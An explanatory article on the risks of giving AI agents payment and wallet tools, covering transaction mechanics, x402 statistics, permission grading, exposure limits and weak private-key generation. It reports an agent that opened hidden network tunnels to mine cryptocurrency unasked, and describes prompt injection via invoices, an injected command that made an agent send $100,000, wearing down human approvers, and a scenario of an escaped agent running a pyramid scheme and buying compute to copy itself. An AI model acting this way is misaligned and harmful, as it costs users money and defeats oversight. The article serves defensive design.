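# Risks of Giving AI Agents Unrestricted Access to Financial Tools

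## How an AI agent moves money

An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it in a loop. At each step, the software gives the model text, called the context, that contains the instructions, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. If the model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function, the software runs the function and adds the result to the context for the next step. The model produces only text, so what an agent can do with money depends on which functions the software will run.

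Developers now give agents functions that send payments, often on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly with no bank in charge. An agent with unrestricted access can create the keys that control funds, sign transfers and send them to the network, and often nobody can reverse them. Things go wrong in four main ways: the agent may send a transaction that nobody intended, a key may leak, a loop of requests may keep spending, or money may leave an account and nobody can work out afterwards who or what authorised it. Each of these starts at some point in an ordinary payment, so it helps to trace a payment from start to finish.

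### A payment of 20 dollars

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a designer, Dana, 20 dollars in USDC for an invoice she sent. USDC is a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a fixed value, and its issuer, Circle, promises to exchange each one for a US dollar. The agent uses a wallet, software that keeps keys and signs with them, on the Ethereum blockchain. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of blockchain agents, describes how such a system turns a plain sentence into a transaction and hides all the technical work from the user. This is convenient, but the user is the only person involved and sees none of the details that would reveal an error.

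The user's prompt gives a name, but the network needs an address, so the agent has to find one in a contact list, an old message or the invoice. An invoice is text from outside, and a model can mistake such text for an instruction, which researchers call prompt injection. The model then writes a tool call to look up the wallet's balance, which is harmless because reading the ledger doesn't change it.

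Next the software builds the transaction. It writes token amounts as whole numbers of the token's smallest unit, called the base unit. USDC has six decimal places, so 20 dollars becomes 20,000,000. For a payment in ether, Ethereum's own currency, the recipient's address goes in one field and the amount in another. For a token payment, the recipient field holds the address of the token's contract, the program that keeps everyone's balances, while Dana's address and the amount go into a data field as a long string of hexadecimal digits. The Ethereum project's guide *Transactions* decodes one real transfer in which the amount is 3b0559f4, or 990,206,452 in ordinary digits. That is about 990 tokens if the token has six decimal places, but less than a billionth of a token if it has eighteen, as many do. The string doesn't include the number of decimal places, so an agent that assumes the wrong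 number can produce a valid transaction for the wrong amount.

The transaction also carries a nonce, a counter that goes up by one with each transaction from the account. The network accepts each number only once, so nobody can resubmit the signed payment to Dana. The nonce doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the agent makes the same request twice, because the second transaction gets the next number and is just as valid. The sender also pays a fee in ether, even when the payment is in dollars, so the agent's wallet has to hold both unless somebody else covers the fee. In an example from *Transactions*, a simple transfer of ether uses 21,000 units of computation at 200 billionths of an ether each, for a fee of 0.0042 ether. A token transfer takes more computation.

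Nobody is committed to anything until the wallet signs the transaction, which requires a private key, a secret number that authorises spending from an address. The Ethereum tutorial *Key pair ETH build* describes the key as essentially a random string of 64 hexadecimal characters. A program can make one instantly, without an application form or anyone's approval, whereas the tutorial notes that opening a bank account takes a visit and a good deal of information. Software computes a 64-byte public key from the private key, and a 20-byte address from the public key, according to *Signing & Key Management*, in the documentation for the Nethereum programming library. Reversing the computation is infeasible in practice, so Dana can publish her address without revealing her private key. Many wallets can regenerate a series of private keys from a seed phrase, usually 12 or 24 ordinary words, so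 anyone who copies the phrase controls all the accounts that use those keys.

The signer holds the key, and it need not be part of the agent. *Account*, a page in the documentation for the Viem library, distinguishes a local account, where the program has access to the raw key, from an account that leaves signing to a separate wallet, where the program knows only the address. Either way, the signer uses the key and the transaction to produce a signature that any computer on the network can check. *Transactions* says the signature proves that the transaction came from the sender and was not fraudulent. Strictly, it proves only that someone or something with the key signed. The same guide describes an ordinary Ethereum account as one "managed by a human", but the network cannot check this. It treats a valid signature the same way whether it comes from a careful accountant or from an agent that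 misread an invoice.

The result is a signed transaction, a transfer order that anyone who holds a copy can submit. Once broadcast to the network, it joins a pool of pending transactions. The sender's only remedy at this point is to sign a replacement with the same nonce and a higher fee, which works only if the network picks the replacement first. When a validator, one of the computers that assemble new blocks of transactions, includes the payment in a block, the contract moves 20,000,000 base units from the user's balance to Dana's. A new block appears on Ethereum about every twelve seconds, so the sender has little time to replace the payment.

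Even then, the ledger could in principle change. The block's status becomes firmer over time until it reaches finality. After that, *Transactions* estimates that only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it. Finality usually takes about a quarter of an hour on Ethereum, but on Arc, a blockchain from Circle, a transaction is typically pending for less than a second and irreversible after that. Meanwhile, the software has returned the transaction's identifier to the model, which tells the user that Dana has her money.

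### Who can stop or reverse a payment

If the user had paid by card, several parties could have stopped or reversed the payment. The bank that issued the card can decline the payment at purchase, and the merchant can cancel it before it settles. Settlement commonly takes one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After that, the merchant can refund the money, and the cardholder can ask the issuing bank for a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment through the card network. The networks' rules allow about four months for many kinds of dispute. The merchant can contest the claim, so the outcome is uncertain, but someone has the authority to review the case.

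Bank transfers vary more. A customer can usually cancel a scheduled transfer before the bank sends it. In the United States the sending side can reverse an ordinary batch transfer within five banking days if it was a duplicate or carried the wrong amount or recipient. A wire or an instant payment is much closer to a blockchain transfer. Once the receiving bank has accepted it, the sender's bank can ask for the money back, and the recipient can often refuse. There is at least a known institution at the other end, with a customer whose identity it has checked. (Legal rights to a refund come on top of these rules and differ by country.)

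With the USDC payment, the user can stop the agent before it signs and can try to replace the transaction while it is pending. After that, with a few exceptions, the user gets the money back only if Dana chooses to return it. The main exception is that a stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze the tokens at an address, as Circle can with USDC and Tether can with USDT, the largest stablecoin. A freeze stops the holder from moving the tokens but does not by itself return them to anyone. Issuers mostly act at the request of courts or police, and a thief can avoid a freeze by first exchanging the tokens for ether, which has no issuer. Some contracts hold funds in escrow or impose a delay, but the user has to choose such a contract beforehand. In 2016, most of the Ethereum community agreed to change the ledger itself after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund, but the change was so contentious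 that the network split in two, and a user can't count on such a step to recover a misdirected 20 dollars.

### What MCP and wallet toolkits add

A developer had to connect the language model to every function in the example. Developers used to write a separate connection for each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a shared standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server lists and describes its tools, and any agent that follows the standard can find and call them. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) covers the crypto exchange Coinbase's MCP server for Base, the blockchain it incubated.

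A wallet toolkit is a library of ready-made functions that create keys, read balances, and build, sign and send transactions. Romandini and colleagues propose an architecture in which a layer between the agent and the ledger does this work and includes a mechanism for a person to approve and sign transactions. The network will accept a payment whether or not a developer has switched that mechanism on.

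With both pieces in place, giving an agent a wallet can require only installing a server and supplying a key or a login. A developer can easily grant the ability to send money along with the ability to read a balance, without considering the two separately. Jin and colleagues found 20,922 registered agent identities that advertise an MCP service. They traced a sample to 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one transaction between January and August 2026. They could see the wallets' activity, but not whether a model's tool call had triggered any particular transaction.

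### How much money agents move

Most of the measurable activity goes through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 so that software can pay for web services. A server answers a request with a price, and the agent only has to sign an authorisation to pay it. An intermediary called the facilitator then broadcasts the payment and covers the network fee. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?* for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, counted about 52.7 million dollars in 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026.

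That is probably the most useful single figure, but it measures all use of the x402 protocol, and an ordinary script can leave the same record as an agent. Hodge therefore excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Of this, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) looked like the work of agents over the whole period. Hodge concedes that the tests may miss an agent that buys one service repeatedly, because they rely on varied prices.

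Harvey gives a larger and more widely circulated figure in *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report from the crypto firm Keyrock. He attributes over 73 million dollars across 176 million transactions to agents, for a period that ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents* gives as May 2025 to April 2026. Harvey treats every x402 payment as an agent's, and Keyrock produced the report with Coinbase and two other companies in the business. His dollar total is also higher than Hodge's for a shorter period, which suggests that the two did not count the same transfers.

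There is good reason to distrust raw counts of x402 payments. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, the money returned to the wallet that paid it or circulated within a closed group of wallets. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster of linked wallets, which could be deliberate inflation or a platform's internal bookkeeping. They estimate that reproducing the entire count would cost only about $356,000 in network fees, which facilitators would pay rather than the people inflating the count.

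Most of these payments are tiny, whether or not they are genuine. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a finding by the analytics firm Chainalysis that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for less than ten cents. Card fees explain much of x402's appeal. At Stripe's standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, cited by Jin and colleagues, the fee on Dana's 20 dollars would be 88 cents, and the fee on a three-cent request for data would be about 30 cents, ten times its price. New wallets also start spending sooner than they did. In late 2025, the median wallet held its first deposit for 73 days before paying for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, Grigera Naón reports, the wait had fallen to 18 minutes.

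These numbers exclude agents that trade tokens, make plain transfers or pay by card, so the total that agents handle could be higher. Based on these numbers, the sums at stake in x402 still seem small. For anyone supervising the payments, their number is a harder problem than their size, since a person can check one payment of 20 dollars but not thousands of payments of a few cents.

### Where the four failures arise

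In the x402 sequence, the agent signs and the facilitator broadcasts with what Hodge describes as "no review in between", and there is no natural place for a confirmation step or a hold. Developers have noticed related gaps. Jin and colleagues collected 2,275 issue reports from 117 software projects in this field and used language models to sort the relevant ones, 377 of which fell into seven categories of problem. Missing security controls were the most common. Issue reports cover only what developers notice and write down, so they are a poor measure of how often users lose money, but they suggest problems in the same part of the process as the 20-dollar example.

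| Failure | Step at which it arises | Human check that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental broadcast | Between building the transaction and sending it, when software signs whatever the model wrote | A person compares recipient, amount and token with the original request before the signature |
| Leaked keys | Creating the key and signing, if the agent or its logs can hold the key or seed phrase | A person decides where the key will live and who can read it before any money arrives |
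| Runaway requests | The return of a result to the model, which can prompt another tool call | A person notices repeated payments and stops the loop |
| Access that nobody can trace | From the prompt to the signature, since the ledger shows an address and no name | A named person approves the payment, and a record links that approval to the transaction |

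## Deciding which financial operations an agent may call

The person who sets up an agent chooses which functions its software will run, and should start by listing the functions available. The list should cover everything the installed tools can do, not just what the task requires, because a wallet toolkit may offer dozens of functions to an agent that needs three. It should also include general-purpose tools, because an agent that can run code or read files may be able to find a key on the disk or write its own payment function. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) raises this possibility and cites an agent under development at Alibaba that opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

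A function that does several things at once should be graded by its riskiest step. For example, a single "pay" function may prepare a transaction, sign it and broadcast it. Splitting such a function up is usually better, because the agent can then do the harmless part alone.

### Grading each operation

For a first sorting, it is enough to ask whether anyone can undo the operation and whether it creates or reveals a secret, such as a private key. Cases are difficult when someone can undo the operation but not its consequences.

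| Operation | Can anyone undo it? | Does it create or reveal a secret? | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a balance | Nothing to undo | No | The agent, freely |
| Simulating a transaction | Nothing to undo | No | The agent, freely |
| Preparing a transaction | Yes, by discarding it | No | The agent, freely |
| Signing | Only by invalidating the signed copy before someone submits it | It uses a secret, and the signature itself needs guarding | The agent may request it, within fixed limits or with a person's approval |
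| Broadcasting | Rarely, and in practice never after finality | No | The same as signing |
| Granting a token allowance | Yes, but not the loss of tokens already taken | No | A person, for a stated amount |
| Changing a limit | Yes, but not the spending in the meantime | No | A person, outside the agent |
| Generating a key | Deleting the key strands any money at its address | It creates one | A person, outside the agent |
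| Exporting a key | No, because nobody can recall a copy | It reveals one | Nobody, through the agent |

Simulating means running a prepared transaction on a copy of the ledger to see which balances it would change. Like reading, it doesn't change the real ledger, but the results do enter the model's context. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, warns that false prices or hidden instructions in such data can lead to a loss even if the agent only gives advice and a person acts on it.

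An agent that can sign transactions but has no broadcast function can still spend money, because an x402 facilitator broadcasts what the agent signs.

A token allowance is a standing permission for another address or program to take tokens from a wallet. Granting one does not change the wallet's balance, so the owner may forget that the permission exists. Changing a spending limit also leaves the balance unchanged, but an agent that can raise its own limit effectively has none. Algithami's safety checklist recommends flagging unlimited allowances as high-risk and delaying changes to the rules or introducing them in stages.

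Tatum's *Safety*, guidance from a company that provides access to blockchains, lets an agent prepare three actions but requires a person to confirm them: deleting a notification subscription, replacing the key that identifies a customer to Tatum's service, and broadcasting a raw transaction. The agent may read a wallet's portfolio without confirmation.

The two lists treat reading the same way. Tatum is stricter about broadcasting and requires a person to confirm every broadcast, whereas the table above would allow fixed limits instead. Tatum's list omits signing because Tatum keeps signing out of the agent entirely, and it keeps private keys out of the model's context. The list also omits allowances, although the same function broadcasts both allowances and payments. Under Tatum's rule, the person confirming an unlimited allowance would have to recognise it in what looks like any other transaction.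 It is therefore safer to grade a transaction by what it does than by the name of the function that sends it.

Deleting a notification subscription would pass both questions, because it involves no secret and the owner can subscribe again. Tatum includes it because the notifications stop without an error message. If the owner relied on them to learn about payments, the agent could go on spending unobserved. A useful third question is whether anyone would notice the operation in time to do something about it.

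### Levels of autonomy and what they cost

Grades apply to single operations, and two recent schemes describe how much an agent may do overall. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, distinguish four levels:

- At Level 0, the agent only advises, and people take every action.
- At Level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve exceptions.
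- At Level 2, the agent carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review them periodically.
- At Level 3, people set high-level goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions.

Algithami grades control over the wallet on a separate scale that starts at L0, where the agent has direct access to the key. L0 is the most dangerous setting on this scale, whereas Level 0 is the safest in the other scheme, so the two are easy to confuse. Stating what the agent may do is clearer than quoting a level.

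Algithami also sorts systems into five patterns by the authority the agent holds. In the safest and least useful pattern, the agent can only read. An agent handling Dana's invoice could check it against earlier messages, but the user would still have to copy the address, enter the amount and sign.

If the agent can also simulate and prepare the payment, the user only has to check and sign it. The number of payments then depends on how many the user can review. Algithami notes that payment previews can be long and technical, and a fast-moving market may leave little time to read them.

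With delegated execution, the wallet allows the agent to pay certain recipients, up to certain amounts, until a certain date. Payments within these limits don't have to wait for approval, and the limits cap the loss if an attacker takes over the agent. However, rules that the blockchain enforces can be slow and expensive to change. For example, the agent can't pay a new designer until somebody adds her to the list of approved recipients.

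Autonomous signing removes most of that waiting but creates other burdens for the owner. Algithami considers continuous monitoring, quick revocation and a switch that stops all signing essential for this pattern. Protecting the key by splitting it among several parties can also slow the agent down, because every signature then takes several rounds of messages, and payments stop when too many parties are offline. The label "autonomous" doesn't specify how strict the rules are. Algithami calls for several layers of checks on this pattern in one passage but elsewhere describes it as having minimal constraints on individual transactions.

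In the last pattern, one agent proposes a payment, others check it, and another carries it out. This protects against a fault in any one agent, but it is slower and more complicated, and the agents may collude. Algithami recommends it when the sums are large and speed is less important.

Two of Algithami's sample configurations illustrate the trade-off. A conservative agent simulates every transaction, needs human approval above $5,000, and may move at most $10,000 per transaction and $50,000 per day. A trading agent skips the simulation so it can act within a tenth of a second, and it may move up to $100,000 per transaction. It also accepts prices up to 2% worse than expected, compared with 0.5% for the conservative agent.

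### Exposure and the separate small wallet

Dollar limits like these are hard to judge without knowing what the wallet holds. An agent's exposure is everything its credentials can reach, regardless of the size of its task. That includes every token balance in the wallet, any other account controlled by the same key or seed phrase, and any money added later. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) traces the problem to the ordinary private key, which gives its holder complete control even though an agent needs only delegated authority.

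Suppose a user keeps 50,000 dollars in USDC in one wallet and asks an agent to pay Dana 20 dollars. If the agent can sign freely for that wallet, a misplaced decimal point or a copied key could cost the user the whole balance, 2,500 times the intended payment. Even Algithami's conservative configuration would set a daily limit equal to the full balance, so only the other rules would protect the money.

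Now suppose the user first moves 200 dollars to a separate wallet with its own key and gives the agent access only to that wallet. Ignoring network fees, the agent can still pay Dana and nine more invoices like hers, but it can lose at most 200 dollars. Marino and Juels cite the agent Lobstar Wilde, which should have sent a tip worth 100 dollars in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but instead sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. If its wallet had held only 200 dollars, the mistake would have cost no more than that.

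The small wallet works only while it stays separate. A fuller calculation is:

exposure = current balance + (size of a top-up × number of top-ups before someone steps in) + amount the agent can take from other wallets

Suppose a script transfers another 200 dollars from the main wallet whenever the small wallet runs out. The main wallet holds 49,800 dollars, enough for 249 top-ups. A runaway loop that spends 200 dollars a minute would empty both wallets in a little over four hours, so the exposure is 50,000 dollars again. If the script allows only one top-up a day and nobody checks for two days, the exposure is 200 + 2 × 200 = 600 dollars.

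An allowance can have the same effect without any transfer in advance. If the main wallet permits the agent's wallet to take up to 1,000 USDC, the exposure without top-ups is 1,200 dollars. If the allowance is unlimited, the exposure returns to 50,000 dollars. Allowances that the agent grants to others also create exposure. An exchange contract with an unlimited allowance over the small wallet can take only 200 dollars today, but it can also take later top-ups, long after the agent has finished its task.

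A hundred agents with separate wallets of 200 dollars each have a combined exposure of 20,000 dollars, and Algithami warns that agents built on similar models or data may fail together. Somebody also has to look after each wallet's key and refill the wallet, and payments on large invoices will fail until they do. A small balance limits only what the owner can lose, so an agent with very little money might still harm other people.

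### Does access to cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

In a position paper they revised in 2026, Marino and Juels argue that combining AI agents with blockchains creates three new "vectors" of harm, which they name Autonomy, Anonymity and Automaticity. They point to four properties of blockchains: no central authority, permanent transactions, users identified by addresses instead of names, and dealings that don't require the parties to trust each other. The last of these comes from smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically when their conditions are met. Agents add speed, scale, a tendency to make errors, and sometimes goals their owners did not intend.

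In one example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Because the contract is autonomous, nobody can easily stop or reverse the harm, and it can go on taking money from victims even after the agent has shut down. Because it is anonymous, investigators may be unable to connect it with the agent, or even to tell that an agent was responsible. Because smart contracts pay out automatically, the agent can also recruit help by using the proceeds to fund another contract that offers a bounty for a crime. People who would not trust an anonymous employer may accept because the contract guarantees payment.

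Marino and Juels say these three vectors do not arise when agents have access only to ordinary money. They also consider access to cryptocurrency a dangerous capability in its own right, because an agent that escaped human control could use it to buy the computing power to copy itself.

Marino and Juels list three opposing views, one of which is that blockchains are less permanent and less anonymous than their argument requires. Exchanges often check identities when people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, investigators can follow payments on the public ledger, and some contracts can be shut down. Marino and Juels accept that these controls make the harms milder, and their proposed defences often rely on them, but they reply that users can avoid many of the controls by choosing lax exchanges or services that disguise where money came from. The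 argument is therefore weaker for an agent that holds only USDC, which Circle can freeze, than for one that holds ether.

Marino and Juels acknowledge the view that people exaggerate the risk of errors and misaligned goals, and that better training will make agents safe enough. They don't answer it directly, but their own cases provide a partial answer. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was an accident, and an attacker injected a command that made AIxbt, another agent, send ether worth $100,000. Neither loss required an agent with harmful goals. Better training would presumably make such losses rarer, but the remaining ones would be just as hard to reverse.

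The objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator seems harder to answer. People ran pyramid schemes through smart contracts before agents did, and in 2016 Juels and others were already describing contracts that pay for crimes. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at scale, make errors, pursue intermediate goals and develop dangerous capabilities, and that the new harms come from combining the two technologies. This is a good reason to expect more harm, but not obviously a new kind of harm. A fraud that no person intended is a better candidate, because there would be nobody for the threat of prosecution to deter. So far that remains hypothetical. The three incidents at the start of their paper are a mistaken transfer, a theft and unauthorised mining.

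The argument applies to some operations far more than others, which matters more for setting permissions than whether the harm is new in kind. The pyramid scheme and the bounty both require the agent to deploy a smart contract, so deployment belongs on the list of operations, graded at least as strictly as broadcasting. Most contracts can't be removed after deployment, and an agent that pays invoices doesn't need to create them. If the agent can pay only approved recipients from a 200-dollar wallet, and has no other access to the blockchain, most of the scenario becomes impossible.

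Marino and Juels propose that developers test agents for harmful behaviour before giving them access, limit their funding and spending, and use wallets that need an additional signature from a person or a more trusted agent. They do not ask for a ban, and they warn that excessive controls would lose the support of blockchain users.

### The case for broad access

Waiting for a person's approval sometimes costs more than an agent's mistake would. Algithami describes blockchain lending services, where a borrower has to keep collateral above a set value. If prices fall overnight and leave too little collateral, other traders race to liquidate the loan for a reward. An agent can add collateral or repay part of the loan at any hour, but if it has to wait until morning for approval, the borrower may lose the collateral, and nobody can reverse that loss either.

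If a person had to approve every payment, services that charge a few cents per request would not be worth using. Grigera Naón reported that most x402 payments on Base are for less than ten cents. If a person earning 30 dollars an hour takes ten seconds to approve a payment, the approval costs about eight cents. A research task that makes 1,000 requests at three cents each would cost 30 dollars in payments and 83 dollars in approvals, and the approvals would take nearly three hours.

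Requiring frequent approval can also be poor protection, because a person who sees two hundred requests a day will probably read them less closely than one who sees two a week. Algithami describes an attack in which an agent submits a run of legitimate-looking transactions until the approvers stop reading them carefully, then submits a similar one with a different destination. Marino and Juels want researchers to study how agents might trick people into rubber-stamping.

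These are good reasons to stop asking a person about every payment, but weaker reasons to give an agent the main wallet. The agent that protects a loan needs permission to add collateral to that loan or repay it, up to a generous limit, and doesn't need to pay anyone else. For small payments, a person can approve a total in advance. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, which lets an agent open a session backed by money in escrow and pay as it goes with signed vouchers. A person can then approve $30 once instead of approving a thousand payments of three cents each.

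Fixed rules let software check instantly whether a recipient is on a list and whether an amount is under a cap, but, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes, deciding whether a permitted recipient is appropriate takes judgement. The paper suggests using thresholds to send unusual or uncertain cases to a person, which keeps most payments fast.

Broad access is hardest to replace in trading, where an agent may need to move large sums within a fraction of a second, sometimes on markets that no one listed in advance. Algithami accepts that trading may require autonomous signing despite the risk, and advises starting with tighter controls and loosening them with experience. A trader who allows autonomous signing can still keep the agent's funds in a separate wallet, and should put in no more than they can afford to lose.

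## Generating private keys

A person should normally create the key for an agent's wallet, but a business that opens a wallet for every customer may want software to do it. Either way, the key has to come from a generator whose output nobody can predict, and it has to be stored immediately where only the signer can read it. Somebody also has to back up the key and test the backup before the wallet receives any money.

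### Random bits and the cost of guessing

Engineers measure unpredictability in bits. A key with *n* bits of randomness is one of 2ⁿ equally likely values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A 12-word seed phrase carries 128 bits and a 24-word phrase carries 256, if the software chose the words at random. Every modern operating system has a cryptographic generator that uses unpredictable hardware events to produce numbers that nobody can work out from earlier ones. The ordinary random-number functions used in games and simulations don't have this property.

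A thief can test guesses at a private key in private. Software turns each guess into an address and looks for that address in a copy of the public ledger. No bank limits the number of attempts, and a single search can find every wallet with the same weakness.

Suppose a program computes keys from a starting number of only 32 bits. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible starting numbers, and a thief making a million guesses a second could try them all in about 72 minutes. Longer keys wouldn't help, because each starting number always produces the same key. With 128 truly random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at the same rate would take about 10²⁵ years. A million computers would cut that to 10¹⁹ years, still hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

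### Keys that a model writes

A language model produces text by giving each possible next fragment a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. This makes it poorly suited to writing out a private key as text, because a key generator has to make every value equally likely.

The best measurements come from *Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular sent several models the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations each. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. Irregular estimated from the frequency of each character at each position that these 16-character passwords had about 27 bits of randomness, compared with about 98 for truly random ones. Irregular could also read some of GPT-5.2's own probabilities, and used them to estimate that one password had about 20 bits when it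 should have had more than 120. The fifteenth character of that password had a probability of 99.7%.

An owner is unlikely to notice that a password is predictable. Password-strength calculators rated one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits because they assess only the characters, not how the model chose them. Even at the highest temperature Claude allows, a setting that makes unlikely text more common, its most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

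Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of randomness, but the repetition alone shows that the passwords were weak. A thief who first tried the password Claude generated most often would have been right 36% of the time. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) also reports weak passwords from three older models, Dolly, LLaMa and Falcon, and suggests that repetitive patterns were probably the cause.

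Irregular tested passwords, not private keys, so its exact numbers don't apply here. An Ethereum key is longer, at 64 hexadecimal digits. If a model averaged one bit of entropy per digit, as GPT-5.2 roughly did per character, the key would have about 64 bits of entropy instead of 256. One computer couldn't try every possible key, but a thief would start with the most likely ones, and Claude's results suggest that a few may be very likely.

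One of Irregular's other examples is closer to a private key. A coding agent wrote an access key for a web service that ended in 24 hexadecimal digits, strictly alternating between numbers and letters. A random string would follow that pattern about once in 36 million times. This shows that the model's predictable patterns extend to hexadecimal, the format that private keys use, although this pattern alone would still leave a 64-digit key with about 189 bits of entropy, which is plenty.

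Seed phrases have some accidental protection against a model inventing them. In the usual format, part of the last word is a checksum, so wallet software rejects about 15 out of 16 random 12-word sequences. A model might get past this by trying again or by repeating a valid example from its training data, which would be worse because other people already have that phrase. A hexadecimal key has no checksum, so almost any 64 digits will work.

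The obvious remedy is to have the agent call a proper generator. Coding agents can do that with one command, but they don't always do so. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a secure command when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up itself when asked to "suggest" one. Newer models may be more reliable, but the safety of the owner's money shouldn't depend on how a request is worded. The software around the model can remove that dependence by rejecting any key that arrives as text from the model.

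### Weak randomness in wallet software

Generating keys with ordinary software instead of a model is necessary but not enough. On 12 July 2023, thieves emptied a large number of Bitcoin wallets within minutes. Two of the victims were friends who had taken unusual care. They had created their 24-word phrases on laptops with no network connection and had entered them only into hardware wallets, small devices that keep keys offline.

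Distrust's *Technical write-up*, by the researchers who investigated the theft for the victims, traced it to Libbitcoin Explorer, a free command-line tool. Users could request a 256-bit seed, but the tool computed it from only 32 bits of the computer's clock, using a random number generator unsuitable for secrets. When the researchers ran the seed command twice with the clock set to the same moment, they got the same 24 words. The first two, "milk sad", gave the flaw its name. The researchers estimated that an average gaming PC could search all the possibilities in a few days at most. This is longer than the 72 minutes above because the PC must also turn each candidate into addresses.

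The main theft took about 29.65 bitcoin, then worth more than $850,000. Distrust put the total at over $900,000 across several currencies, but warned that thieves may have used other flaws to empty some of the wallets. The researchers had found over 2,600 weak wallets by the time they published, and two years later Distrust's *Update #13* (2025) added more than 224,000.

Libbitcoin's developers said this was not a bug, because a page of their documentation warned that the command could weaken keys. The warning was easy to miss, since other pages of the documentation and examples in the well-known handbook *Mastering Bitcoin* used the command without it. Agents are particularly at risk because a model that learned from such examples could repeat them in a wallet script, and the script would run without an error.

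A much larger case involved Coldcard, a hardware wallet from the Canadian firm Coinkite. In March 2021, a firmware change made it use a predictable software generator instead of its physical source of random numbers. Coinkite explains that the firmware still compiled without errors because the functions for the two sources had the same form. Thefts began in July 2026, and CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) reports a loss of 1,778.84 bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses. Grigera Naón's *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (2026) valued a slightly higher early count of the stolen bitcoin at nearly $116 million.

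The evidence that weak keys caused the thefts is strong but incomplete. The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) noted in August that nobody had publicly rebuilt a victim's seed and matched it to an emptied address. However, Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #416* (2026) reported that several developers reproduced the attack immediately with help from AI models.

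| Randomness | Example | Time to try every value at a million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | One password from GPT-5.2 | 1 second |
| 27 bits | Passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 minutes |
| 32 bits | Milk Sad wallets | 72 minutes |
| 40 bits | Older Coldcard models | About 13 days |
| 72 bits | Newer Coldcard models, on Coinkite's estimate | About 150 million years |
| 128 bits | A sound 12-word phrase | About 10²⁵ years |

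Nobody outside Coinkite has confirmed the 72-bit figure, and how hard an attack would actually be depends on what the thief knows about the device.

The owner of an affected seed has to create a new seed and move the money, because neither installing the corrected firmware nor entering the old seed into a different wallet repairs it. Distrust sensibly recommends using only heavily audited software, but at least 15 independent reviews of Coldcard missed the flaw over five years. For a large balance, relying on more than one generator is safer. Coinkite considers seeds safe from this flaw if the owner added at least 50 private rolls of a fair die, which supply about 129 bits on their own. Requiring signatures from devices by different makers also helps, because one weak key is then not enough to move the money.

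### What the generation tool returns

Even a perfectly random key can be unsafe from the start if the tool that generates it sends it to the wrong recipient. Some tools return the private key to the agent along with the address. The key then enters the model's context and can pass through the model provider's servers and end up in logs. Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* mentions a wallet that lost $500,000 after a key leaked through a compromised router, a service that forwards an application's requests to different models.

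A better tool creates the key inside the signer and returns only the address, perhaps with a name for the wallet. The agent can still give the address to a customer, check its balance and submit payments to the signer for approval. The agent can't reveal the key because it never receives it. A hijacked agent could still request payments, so the limits on the signer matter as much as before.

An agent can transact without possessing a private key by using a separate signer, although *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, claims that the agent must possess one. Alchemy, which sells wallet services, gives the agent a limited, expiring session that the owner can revoke, without giving it access to the owner's key.

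When a tool generates a private key and returns only the address, the owner depends on whoever runs the signer, and it can be hard to find out where the key is stored. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) describes Coinbase's Agentic Wallets as keeping keys in Coinbase's own secure infrastructure. Nunes (2026) reviewed an agent wallet with a Coinbase email login and found the key in a desktop app's local storage, with no seed phrase and no way to export it. If these are the same product, at least one description is wrong or out of date. A buyer should ask the vendor where the key is stored and what happens if the machine fails.

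### Wallets that nobody can open

An agent can also lose the user's money by losing the private key. Suppose it creates a new wallet, moves 200 dollars into it and pays Dana her 20. If the key existed only in that session's memory, or on a temporary computer that the platform then deletes, nobody can sign for the address anymore. The user can still see the other 180 dollars but can't spend them. No institution can issue a replacement key, and the owner can't realistically guess it any more than a thief could.

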